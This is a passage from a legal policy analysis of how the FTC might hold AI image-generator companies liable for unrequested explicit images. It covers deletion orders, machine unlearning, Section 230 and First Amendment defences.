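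Commentators disagree about whom the FTC chair meant. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presented his remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents. Hennis says Reuters took them to be about developers who instruct agents, but thinks the logic applies to whoever gave the instruction. That interpretation fits best with the Rytr decision. A subscriber who orders 10,000 fake reviews has given the instruction and should answer for them, and a company that gives its own agents a hacking task cannot blame anyone else.

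Ferguson's remark fits less well with *Neovi*. Thieves gave every fraudulent instruction on Qchex, but the company was still liable for carrying them out. Ferguson was speaking at a conference about agents, so he may not have meant to rule out shared responsibility between a toolmaker and its user. His dissent allows for shared responsibility when the toolmaker knows what the user is doing.

His principle also doesn't resolve cases where nobody asked for the harm. If "car accident" returns a picture of a woman in her underwear, neither Microsoft nor the user has instructed the model to draw one. The record is more useful as evidence if the company's own software changed the request. A prompt rewriter adds words that the company's system chose, and a preset such as "spicy" adds whatever instructions the company attached to it. The FTC could ask for the exact text that reached the model and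 see who introduced the sexual content.

Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorized each task, and calls this a "de facto federal standard." One remark at a conference is weak evidence for such a standard, but a company that wants to blame its users will need some record of what they asked for.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new AI rules, although experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. Part of the difficulty is intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because the main federal one requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Unfairness law avoids that problem because the FTC does not have to prove intent.

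### From the developer to the open-weight model

The FTC has little experience with harm from what AI systems produce. Forkast, a trade publication, counts at least 13 FTC cases about AI since September 2024 and describes them all as about marketing claims. That description overlooks Rytr, but the FTC has since repudiated that case. Responsibility for an explicit image may also be spread among several companies, and the precedents become less useful the further a company is from the finished image.

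*Neovi* applies most directly to the deployer, which runs the product, delivers the picture and receives the complaints. A developer that lets other companies use its model over the internet could also be liable, because its computers may produce the image. The FTC sued both Neovi and G7, the company that printed the checks, and the court held both liable.

OpenAI knew from its own tests that DALL·E 3, the model behind Copilot Designer, sometimes produced racy images from innocent prompts, and Shane Jones had warned Microsoft. Each company could claim that the other was better placed to prevent such images. Under *Neovi*, that claim wouldn't excuse either company, but the decision contains no guidance on how to divide the blame.

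European law is more explicit. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that develops a system and the one that uses it. Hennis explains that under a revised directive on defective products, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Section 5 has no such rule. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and covers personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health, property damage, and some loss of data. A woman who became ill because of a fake nude might therefore be able to use it, but humiliation alone would probably not be enough.

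The lack of a rule matters for fine-tuners, who train an existing model further on a smaller set of pictures, often to teach it a style or a face. Someone who sells a version that specializes in nudes of a particular actress is much like a maker of punchboards. The original developer could argue that it did not make that version and could not have stopped it. McKeown wrote that other people's contributions do not "magically erase" a company's role. But Neovi created every check itself, while the original developer creates none of the fine-tuner's images. Courts have apparently not decided whether Section 5 covers a fine-tuner, or whether a hobbyist who gives the altered model away is engaged in commerce.

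The publisher of an open-weight model is even harder to hold responsible. It releases the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. McKeown relied on Neovi having "created and controlled" a system that helped fraudsters. The publisher of an open model gives up control at release, so it can't see prompts, block abusive users, or stop people from turning off the filters, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues did.

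The FTC would therefore have to find the unfair practice in something the publisher did earlier, such as releasing a model it had trained on pornography without testing whether the model could be used to undress people. The FTC could argue that abuse was predictable. The publisher would cite the Rytr order and reply that its model has many legitimate uses and that it does not know who downloaded it. No court appears to have ruled on such a case. Even if the FTC won, an order against the publisher would not reach copies already downloaded.

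## Orders to delete models

Since 2019 the FTC has ordered several companies to destroy models as well as data. Supporters often call this algorithmic disgorgement, after a court remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. A large image model may be its developer's most valuable asset, so an order to delete it could cost the company far more than an order to install a filter. But the FTC has issued nearly all its deletion orders because of how companies got their data, and an image model can produce unrequested explicit output even if its developer had the right to use all its training images.

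Orders to delete models address a weakness in orders to delete only data. A company that trained a model on photos it had no right to use loses very little by deleting the photos, because the model still works without them. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives two main reasons to delete the model too. Companies have less to gain from taking data if they will lose the model, so the remedy deters them. The model can also keep causing harm, either by being used to infer things about people from its training data or by reproducing that data. Google researchers, for instance, extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT.

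As Wilf-Townsend recounts, the law professor Tiffany Li calls the trace that data leaves in a model its "algorithmic shadow." Li would go further than the FTC has and make deletion a right that individuals could use under privacy law. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner when the first orders came out, used the words "Not worth it" to sum up the orders' message to companies that train models on illegally collected data.

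### From a personality quiz to a photo app

The first case involved Cambridge Analytica, a firm that profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher who ran a Facebook app, to survey Americans about their personalities and collect their Facebook data. At first, half of the people surveyed refused to share the data. The app then displayed a promise not to download "your name or any other identifiable information," but it still collected users' Facebook IDs.

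In *Opinion of the Commission*, Phillips writes that the app took data from at least 250,000 users and at least 50 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan trained an algorithm on the users' survey answers and "likes," then used it to score the personalities of friends who had never taken the survey.

In November 2019, the FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part." The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it. The company had ten days from that date to delete everything, and then had to confirm the deletion under oath. It had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the new remedy.

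Everalbum, the next company, was still in business and ran a photo storage app called Ever, which used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. It told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but according to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), it gave that choice only to people in a few places, such as Illinois and Texas. It also kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts.

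The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts within 30 days. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of faces, unless the users concerned had consented by then. Within the same 90 days, it had to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' faces or other biometric information, even if everyone whose photos it had used later consented.

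Wilf-Townsend traces similar terms through later settlements:

| Case | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its Kurbo app (2022) | Unlawful collection of children's information | Models developed with that information |
| Ring (2023) | Mishandling of customers' home video recordings | The recordings, and models developed from reviewing them, unless that was "technically infeasible" |
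| Edmodo (2023) | Unlawful collection of children's information by an education company | Models developed with that information |
| Amazon Alexa (2023) | Keeping children's voice recordings to train speech recognition, and misleading parents about deletion | No existing models |
| Avast (2024) | Selling browsing data after promising to block tracking | The data, and models and software based on it |

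The FTC used much the same wording against three data brokers, X-Mode in 2024 and Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025.

The FTC has not ordered deletion consistently. Amazon could keep models it had already improved with children's voices, and lost only the right to train on recordings it should have deleted. The exception for Ring could reward a company for mixing its data so thoroughly that nobody can separate it. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but let it keep the algorithms it had trained on that data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, and later called the Everalbum settlement "an important course correction."

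In all of these cases, the FTC objected to how the company obtained, kept or used people's information, so Everalbum would have had to destroy its models even if they had grouped every photo correctly.

### Rite Aid and its false matches

The case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid is the closest precedent for unsafe outputs, because its face recognition system's errors harmed people. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. With two outside companies, it built a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The software alerted staff when it matched a customer to someone in the database.

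The FTC alleged in 2023 that thousands of these alerts were wrong. The software sometimes matched a customer with someone whose picture came from a store thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed people, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They accused some customers, in front of friends or family, of shoplifting. False alerts were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mostly white ones.

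The agency charged that using the technology this way was unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, or asked either supplier whether anyone had tested it. It let low-quality pictures into the database, did not track how often alerts were wrong, and did not train employees properly. When it later adopted a version that let employees report bad matches, it did not make sure they reported them.

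Much of the FTC's case against Rite Aid could also describe a badly run image generator. The company deploys a model without measuring how often it makes mistakes, and ignores ways to reduce them. The mistakes also affect one group more than others, as when image models sexualize women more often than men. Rite Aid had bought its technology from others, much as Microsoft built Copilot Designer on OpenAI's model, but the FTC still held Rite Aid responsible for checking whether the product worked.

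The injuries in the Rite Aid case were easier to prove, though. A customer confronted by police over a false match suffers a more serious injury than an adult who sees an unexpected nude image. Rite Aid's customers were also often unaware of the system, because the company did not tell them about it and discouraged employees from doing so.

To settle the case, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, which covered its online store as well, according to Inside Privacy. The settlement also set conditions for other automated systems that use biometric information to track people or flag them as security risks, and for face recognition after the ban ends. Rite Aid must:

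- put safeguards in place against harm to customers, and stop using a system if it cannot control the risks;
- tell people when it adds them to a database, and when it acts against them because of a match;
- investigate complaints about such actions and answer them in writing;
- post clear notices in its stores;
- delete the biometric information it collects within five years.

Rite Aid's chief executive has to certify every year that the company is complying.

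The order also required Rite Aid to delete the pictures it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The deletion requirement still depended on which data had been used to develop a model. A supplier could apparently keep a face-matching model trained entirely on other pictures, even though that model had produced the false matches. The order's ban and conditions, rather than the deletion requirement, addressed the false matches.

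The case is a weak precedent because it ended in a settlement, and Rite Aid had unusually little reason to fight. It was going through bankruptcy, and the FTC had accused it of violating a 2010 data security order. Biometric Update's *Rite Aid's proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years* reported that the company denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier. A company that depended on an image generator for its revenue would have much more to lose from a five-year ban. Developers replace models so often that the ban would effectively be permanent for any model it covered.

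### When the training data was lawful

The usual deletion clause covers models that a company developed with wrongly collected data. It would not apply to a model whose developer licensed every picture it used, even if the model sometimes produces a nude image when a user asks for a picture of a picnic. The FTC would have to ask for deletion on the ground that the model itself is too dangerous to keep.

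The FTC would also have to explain what deletion would achieve. If the developer trained a new model on the same pictures in the same way, the new model would probably have the same fault. Deletion would then cost the company a great deal and protect users only until the replacement was ready. To fix the problem, the FTC would have to order changes in how the company trains, tests or filters its models, which might make deletion unnecessary.

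Deletion fits better in three situations:

- The developer trained the model on pictures it could not lawfully have, such as nonconsensual intimate imagery or images of child sexual abuse.
- The company secretly trained the model on photos that users had uploaded for another purpose, which is very close to what Everalbum did.
- The model has hardly any use except undressing people in photos, so the public would lose almost nothing.

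The first situation may be fairly common, since large training sets such as LAION-5B have contained images of child sexual abuse. A developer in that position would probably offer to remove the illegal images and their effects from the model instead of deleting it.

### What unlearning can guarantee

Machine unlearning methods try to remove what a trained model learned from particular data, such as one picture. This is much harder than deleting the picture from a folder, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers, and nobody can find the ones that hold a particular picture. The surest method is to delete the picture from the training set and train a new model from scratch.

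*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Amazon researchers, surveys the alternatives to deleting a model. One is to adjust the finished model to cancel the effect of certain pictures it was trained on. This can take little computation, but the developer can say only that the effect has probably become very small, and the mathematics behind many of these methods does not hold for large models.

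Another approach is to divide the data into parts before training and train a separate small model on each. If one part contains illegal pictures, the developer drops or retrains only the small model that used it. In tests on image classifiers, such methods cut the time needed to remove a picture to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the classifiers made more mistakes. The advantage disappears if the illegal pictures are scattered through every part, as explicit pictures from the open internet might well be.

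A third approach, differential privacy, adds noise during training so that no single picture can affect the model much. Suppose an investigator tries to tell from the finished model whether its developer used a particular picture, with a test that wrongly says yes with probability α. The chance that the test correctly says yes is then at most

e^ε × α + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. If α is 5%, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the investigator will detect a picture that the developer did use no more than about 5.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. But the protection weakens quickly for groups of pictures. For 30 related pictures, ε is in effect 3, the limit rises to 100%, and the guarantee is worthless. A developer therefore could not use it to show that thousands of pornographic pictures had no effect on a model.

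*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024; extended in 2025) distinguishes *removal*, which takes the influence of particular data out of a model, from *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely. Even perfect removal does not control what the model produces. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's own photos with the character in them. Similarly, a model that has never seen pornography could learn about bodies from medical pictures, paintings and beach photos.

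If a developer removed every picture that shows skin from the training data, the model would draw people badly. OpenAI's broad filters for sexual content had a similar effect on pictures of women.

Removing a person's data from a model does not protect them from the most common kind of abuse. A user who wants a fake nude of a classmate uploads her photo, so the model does not need to have been trained on images of her. Bogen and colleagues point out more generally that a user can supply through the prompt any information that a developer has removed from the model.

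Suppression is closer to what the FTC would want. A developer can train the model further to avoid nudity, or put a filter around it. Neither method is fully effective, and later training can undo the first. The paper cites research in which a model that had unlearned dangerous biology regained that knowledge after more training on harmless, unrelated material. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, since users can retrain it.

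Bogen and colleagues doubt that the technology will improve much soon. They suggest that regulators ask whether a company made reasonable best efforts. This fits unfairness law, which has never required perfect safety. The paper shows what developers cannot guarantee, but it does not measure how much unlearning would reduce the number of explicit images in practice. If a method cut that number by 90% and did not affect other images, the FTC would have good reason to want it, even without a guarantee. The agency could test this by running the same harmless prompts before and after unlearning.

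### Choosing among five remedies

For a model trained on lawful data, the FTC could consider at least five remedies:

| Remedy | What it does about unrequested explicit output | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full deletion | Stops the company from using this model | A new model trained the same way will probably have the same fault |
| Retraining without explicit pictures | Makes the model worse at drawing nudity | Expensive, and can make it worse at drawing women |
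| Machine unlearning | Makes explicit images less likely, usually for less money | The effect may wear off, and other pictures may suffer |
| Output filter | Stops explicit images whatever caused them | Makes mistakes, and people can remove it from a model they run themselves |
| Suspension until the product passes tests | Stops explicit images from the product in the meantime | Users lose the harmless images too |

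An output filter is usually the best first step because it is inexpensive and does not change the model. Retraining or unlearning makes more sense for an unreleased open-weight model, since the developer cannot control filters after release.

Suspension is most useful when a company has no working filter or has ignored repeated warnings. It resembles the Rite Aid ban, but it would end when the product passed its tests rather than on a fixed date, which would give the company a reason to fix the fault quickly. It is also reversible, so if the FTC is wrong about the danger, the company loses some weeks of business but keeps its model.

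If the fault lay in one feature, such as photo editing or a "spicy" preset, the FTC would do better to suspend only that feature than the whole product, because users would lose much less. In the hypothetical example used earlier to weigh a filter's costs and benefits, removing the whole generator did more good than harm only if the average explicit image caused about $100 of injury. The same threshold applies to a suspension while it lasts.

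The FTC would also need to word any deletion clause carefully. A filter that blocks explicit images has to be trained on such images, as OpenAI's was. If the agency copied the Everalbum wording and ordered a company to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with unlawfully obtained explicit pictures, the order could also force the company to delete a filter that it had trained on those pictures and was using to protect its users.

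### The problem of proportion

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion in suitable cases, but argues that the FTC's wording creates a "no bad bytes" rule. Because the orders cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data, a company could lose a model over a tiny amount of such data. In his example, Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4 over 0.000009% of its training data.

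Under traditional disgorgement, unlike an order to delete a model, a court takes only the profit that came from the wrong, and the person asking for it has to offer evidence for a reasonable estimate. Many large general-purpose models would fail this test, but in Wilf-Townsend's view, Cambridge Analytica's algorithms and Everalbum's models probably passed it, because much of their value seems to have come from data the companies should not have had.

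But measuring by profit can mislead in the other direction when the data is explicit. Illegal intimate pictures might make up one training picture in a million and add nothing to a model's commercial value, yet account for much of its ability to produce similar pictures, which would do considerable harm. Wilf-Townsend recognizes that a full assessment has to consider the harm as well as the developer's gain.

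He proposes that before ordering deletion, courts ask the questions they already ask before granting an injunction: how much the company knew and how blameworthy it was, whether the people the model harms would suffer more than the company and the public that would lose it, and whether a narrower remedy would work. All three answers would favor keeping a general image model with a rare fault, provided that its developer had tested it and responded to complaints. They would probably all favor deleting an app that its owner advertised for undressing women.

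Li and other supporters of the remedy would answer that the penalty is meant to be severe, because fines have often failed to deter large companies, and a company that might lose its best model over a few unsafe images will check its data more carefully. This argument is strongest for data, because a developer chooses what to collect. It is weaker for unsafe outputs, which even a careful developer cannot eliminate. If a company could lose its model over any explicit image, its safest response would be to block every picture of a person who might be wearing a swimsuit.

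Straub (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* that deletion punishes everyone because it destroys data and advances that others could use. He suggests making the material public instead. That might work for a model that predicts crop yields, but it would be the worst option for a model that generates fake nude images of real people, because anyone could then run a copy without filters.

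### Whether a court would uphold a deletion order

According to Wilf-Townsend, no company had challenged the FTC's authority to order model deletion by the time he wrote, and no court had ruled on it. No statute or regulation mentioned the remedy specifically. Slaughter based the remedy on the FTC's general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law," which leaves much room to argue about what is reasonable.

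In federal court, the FTC would rely on its power to seek permanent injunctions. The Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that this power does not let the agency recover money for past wrongs. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling does not bar deletion orders because they take no money and prevent only future use of the model.

He is probably right, but the FTC would have to be careful about how it defended the order. Its officials have usually justified deletion as taking away what a company gained by its wrongdoing, which sounds much like the backward-looking relief the Court refused to allow. If the agency argued instead that it was preventing future harm, it would have to show that the model was likely to keep causing harm and that a filter would not be enough. It could show this fairly easily for an undressing app, but would struggle to do so for a general image generator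 with a good filter.

The Eleventh Circuit's objection to vague orders in *LabMD* would be less of a problem for an order to delete a named model, because a judge can easily tell whether the company has destroyed it. Phrases such as "in whole or in part" make the order's scope uncertain once the company has built other models from the named one.

### Copies and descendants

A deletion order is also limited by the FTC's ability to find every copy. Cambridge Analytica had to give the agency the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it. This requirement made sense because, as Phillips noted, others still had the data even though Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate had already assured Facebook that they had deleted it.

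Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had destroyed its models, and the FTC could inspect its records and interview its staff. These checks may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own computers, but they would not help much with an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

The problem is even harder when a developer has trained a newer model on pictures that the old one generated, or has made the newer model by training the old one further. The FTC's two earliest orders differ on this point, perhaps by accident. Everalbum had to destroy models it had developed "using" its customers' biometric information, and a company could argue that a model trained only on artificial faces had not used any. Cambridge Analytica had to destroy whatever "originated" even partly from the data, which is much more likely to include such a model. Under that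 wording, a developer might have to destroy several generations of models because of pictures used to train only the first.

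## Platform immunity and free speech as defences

A company sued over an unsafe image would try to have the case dismissed long before a judge considered ordering it to delete its model. It could argue that federal law holds the user, not the company, responsible for the image, or that the image is speech that the government may not punish. Both arguments are stronger for images that users requested than for images nobody wanted.

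### Who supplied the picture

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." As Reason magazine explains, a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for the post, not Meta. Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law but none for civil suits by the FTC.

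The statute gives a company immunity only for information provided by "another" information content provider. It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A picture can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses its immunity.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this definition to an unfairness case in *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009). Accusearch ran a website that sold records of other people's phone calls. It passed each customer's order to an outside researcher, who could hardly get these confidential records without fraud or theft. The FTC called the sales unfair. Accusearch answered that it had only passed on records that came from the researchers.

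The judges held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content." Accusearch had invited orders for confidential records and paid people to get them, so it had no immunity. A neutral service, such as a message board where some users post libels, would keep its immunity.

Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result but thought Section 230 was irrelevant, because the FTC had sued over Accusearch's conduct rather than the content of the records. This view would support an FTC complaint about a missing filter. But he wrote only for himself, and courts have often treated a website's failure to screen its users' posts as part of publishing them.

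### From "car accident" to a corrected draft

When a model generates a picture of a woman in her underwear from the prompt "car accident", the user has supplied nothing sexual. The *Accusearch* judges used encouragement to decide when a service shares responsibility for something another person made. Under that test, the company might argue that it never encouraged sexual pictures and even tried to prevent them. But no other person made this picture, unless one counts the people whose pictures the developer used for training.

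A 2025 ruling against LiveRamp, a company that sells profiles of people, suggests that the argument about training pictures would fail. The judge held that LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the profiles, since they were not simply content from users, according to extracts in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026). An image model changes its source material far more than a data broker does. The company behind the model would have a better argument if the model had reproduced an existing photograph almost exactly.

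Edits of a user's photo are a harder case because the user supplies both the photo and the instruction. If the software only sharpens a photo that is already a nude, the offensive content came from the user. If the user asks it to undress a clothed classmate, the software adds a body that was not in the photo, so the company helped to create the offensive content even though the user requested it. A preset such as "spicy" would weaken the company's defence further. According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to the housing site Roommates.com because it made users disclose protected characteristics through a drop-down menu, and so helped to create discriminatory content.

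The immunity defence is most plausible for text that follows a prompt closely. Suppose a user writes a sexual story about a colleague and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling. Nearly everything that could hurt the colleague was in the prompt. If the user had typed only the colleague's name and asked for a sexual story, the model would have generated the details. Many requests fall between these two, and a judge would probably have to compare the prompt with the output to see where the harmful details came from.

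### Rulings on generated content

A federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, considered a similar question in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. People who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued Meta over the scam advertisements that had drawn them in. They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea into finished text and pictures, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but he said the "language is still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

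On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements. The scammers had made those advertisements themselves, and Meta's tools treated the advertisements like any others.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June, when Seeborg held that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, their case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. That statute would not stop the FTC from bringing an unfairness case, which rests on federal law. But *Bouck* is a modest precedent, since Seeborg had to assume the allegations were true and his ruling does not bind other judges.

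Goldman thinks one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 has limited use when a model produces something new, rather than repeating material from its index or from the user. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think Seeborg was wrong, because a generative tool's output depends on what the user types and the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose, which makes it neutral. This is a fair description of a photo editor that a few people abuse, but it doesn't help a company whose model adds nudity in response to a harmless request, because the user had no unlawful purpose that could explain the output.

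The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that Section 230 immunity should extend to generative platforms. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described Twitter's recommendation algorithms as passive and indifferent to content. However, that case concerned aiding terrorism rather than Section 230, and the posts existed before Twitter recommended them. During oral argument in a related case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" what others have made, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. His remark was exploratory, and the Court did not decide the question.

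Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote in July 2026 that courts seem more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity, at least when a company asks for an early dismissal. Suits over Grok may test the immunity more directly. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) discusses the Section 230 issue in that case. Four other people have brought a proposed class action in San José, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). That summer the company was still trying to move the case to Texas, so the judge had preliminary matters to settle before any question of immunity.

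### Which sexual images are protected speech

If a Section 230 defence fails because the company created the picture, the company can argue that the picture is its own speech. The First Amendment protects that speech unless it belongs to one of a few narrow categories.

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if an average person applying community standards would find that it appeals as a whole to prurient interest, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. An image of a woman in her underwear beside a wrecked car clearly would not meet this test. Much explicit imagery of adults is also lawful.

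The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, even when they are not obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without a real child, but it left in place a separate provision on altered pictures of identifiable children. A nude made from a classmate's school photo is therefore much easier to prohibit than a nude of a child who does not exist, which the government can generally punish only if it is obscene.

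The Supreme Court has not recognized nonconsensual intimate imagery of adults as a category of speech unprotected by the First Amendment. But several state supreme courts, including Minnesota's in 2020, have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Those decisions relied heavily on privacy, which is a weaker justification for restricting fake nudes, so they do not settle whether similar laws against generated pictures are constitutional.

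In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI technology that makes fake nude images of real people, with only one legislator voting against the ban, and xAI sued in July on free speech grounds. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images and had waited almost three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. A federal appeals court then put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

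Both results are narrow. Frank's decision rested mostly on delay and the balance of harms, and a temporary hold is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional. A legal scholar interviewed by MPR News (2026) thought the state had a better case than California did for its law on political deepfakes, which a court had largely blocked, because political speech gets such strong protection.

### Whether a model's output is speech at all

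In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge declined to assume that a chatbot's words count as speech. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them sexual, with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. Her claims included negligence, defective design and a violation of Florida's law against unfair and deceptive practices.

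Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage," because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She let most of the claims continue, including the one under Florida's consumer protection law. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations.

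Conway did not decide that chatbot output is never speech, that the app was defective, or that it caused Setzer's death. She also did not rule on Section 230, because the company had not relied on it in its motion. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Her doubts may not last. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that developers express judgments when they choose what a model learns from and how it should behave. They note that the Supreme Court has given full protection to video games, whose content also varies with what the user does, and that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. The right to receive information helps an adult who was refused a nude image they asked for, but it does little for a company that sent one to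 a user who wanted a picture of a picnic.

### Age checks after Paxton

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court made it easier to require age checks. It voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires a commercial website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that checking adults' ages burdens their rights only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, wanted the stricter test that courts usually apply to laws aimed at the content of speech.

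*Paxton* would help the FTC defend an order to check ages before anyone turns on an adult mode. It gives less support to an age check for an entire chatbot, since most of what people do with a chatbot has nothing to do with sex. The statute in *Paxton* also described the material and the methods of verification in some detail, whereas the FTC would be relying on the word "unfair." And a picture of a woman in her underwear may not be obscene even for a 13-year-old, in which case the reasoning in *Paxton* would not cover it.

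### Product design or content

The FTC would describe a duty to test and filter as a rule about product safety. The company would answer that a filter for sexual images has to examine what the images show, and that a rule that depends on subject matter is a rule about content. Both descriptions are accurate because the defect in an image generator is the picture itself, so Conway's distinction between a product's design and its ideas helps less here than it first seems to.

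A better approach is to ask whose choice the rule protects. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from mailing them advertisements they found sexually provocative. The householder made that decision, and the sender could still mail everyone else. In *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Court struck down a ban on showing nudity at drive-in theaters whose screens were visible from the street. The city had made the decision for everyone, although offended passers-by could look away.

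A filter that blocks nudity only when the user did not request it is more like the law in *Rowan*, because the user's own prompt determines what gets through. An order to block all nudity would be more like Jacksonville's ban, and worse in that it would also apply to people who wanted to see nudity. The comparison with *Rowan* is imperfect because householders had to object to a particular sender, whereas the FTC would be presuming that people who ask for a picnic scene don't want nudity, which seems safe to presume.

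| Duty | Effect on lawful speech | First Amendment risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure how often harmless prompts return sexual images | Blocks nothing | Low |
| Publish the result | Makes the company state a fact | Fairly low, if the definition of "sexual" is uncontroversial |
| Block sexual images that users did not request | Loses some harmless pictures by mistake | Moderate |
| Check ages before turning on an adult mode | Inconveniences adults and costs them some privacy | Moderate, and lower since *Paxton* |
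| Block all nudity | Denies adults lawful pictures they asked for | High |

Even the duty to publish failure rates could be challenged on free speech grounds. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, cites a Ninth Circuit decision against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech. The judges thought the law forced the companies to express opinions on disputed topics. A failure rate is closer to a fact, though people who disagree about which images are sexual will also disagree about the rate.

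These questions may rarely reach a judge, because most companies settle.

### The FTC's proposed statement on steering

In July 2026 the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft proposes the agency's own theory of when a company wrongs its users by shaping a model's output, but it deals with deception, not unfairness. President Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs."

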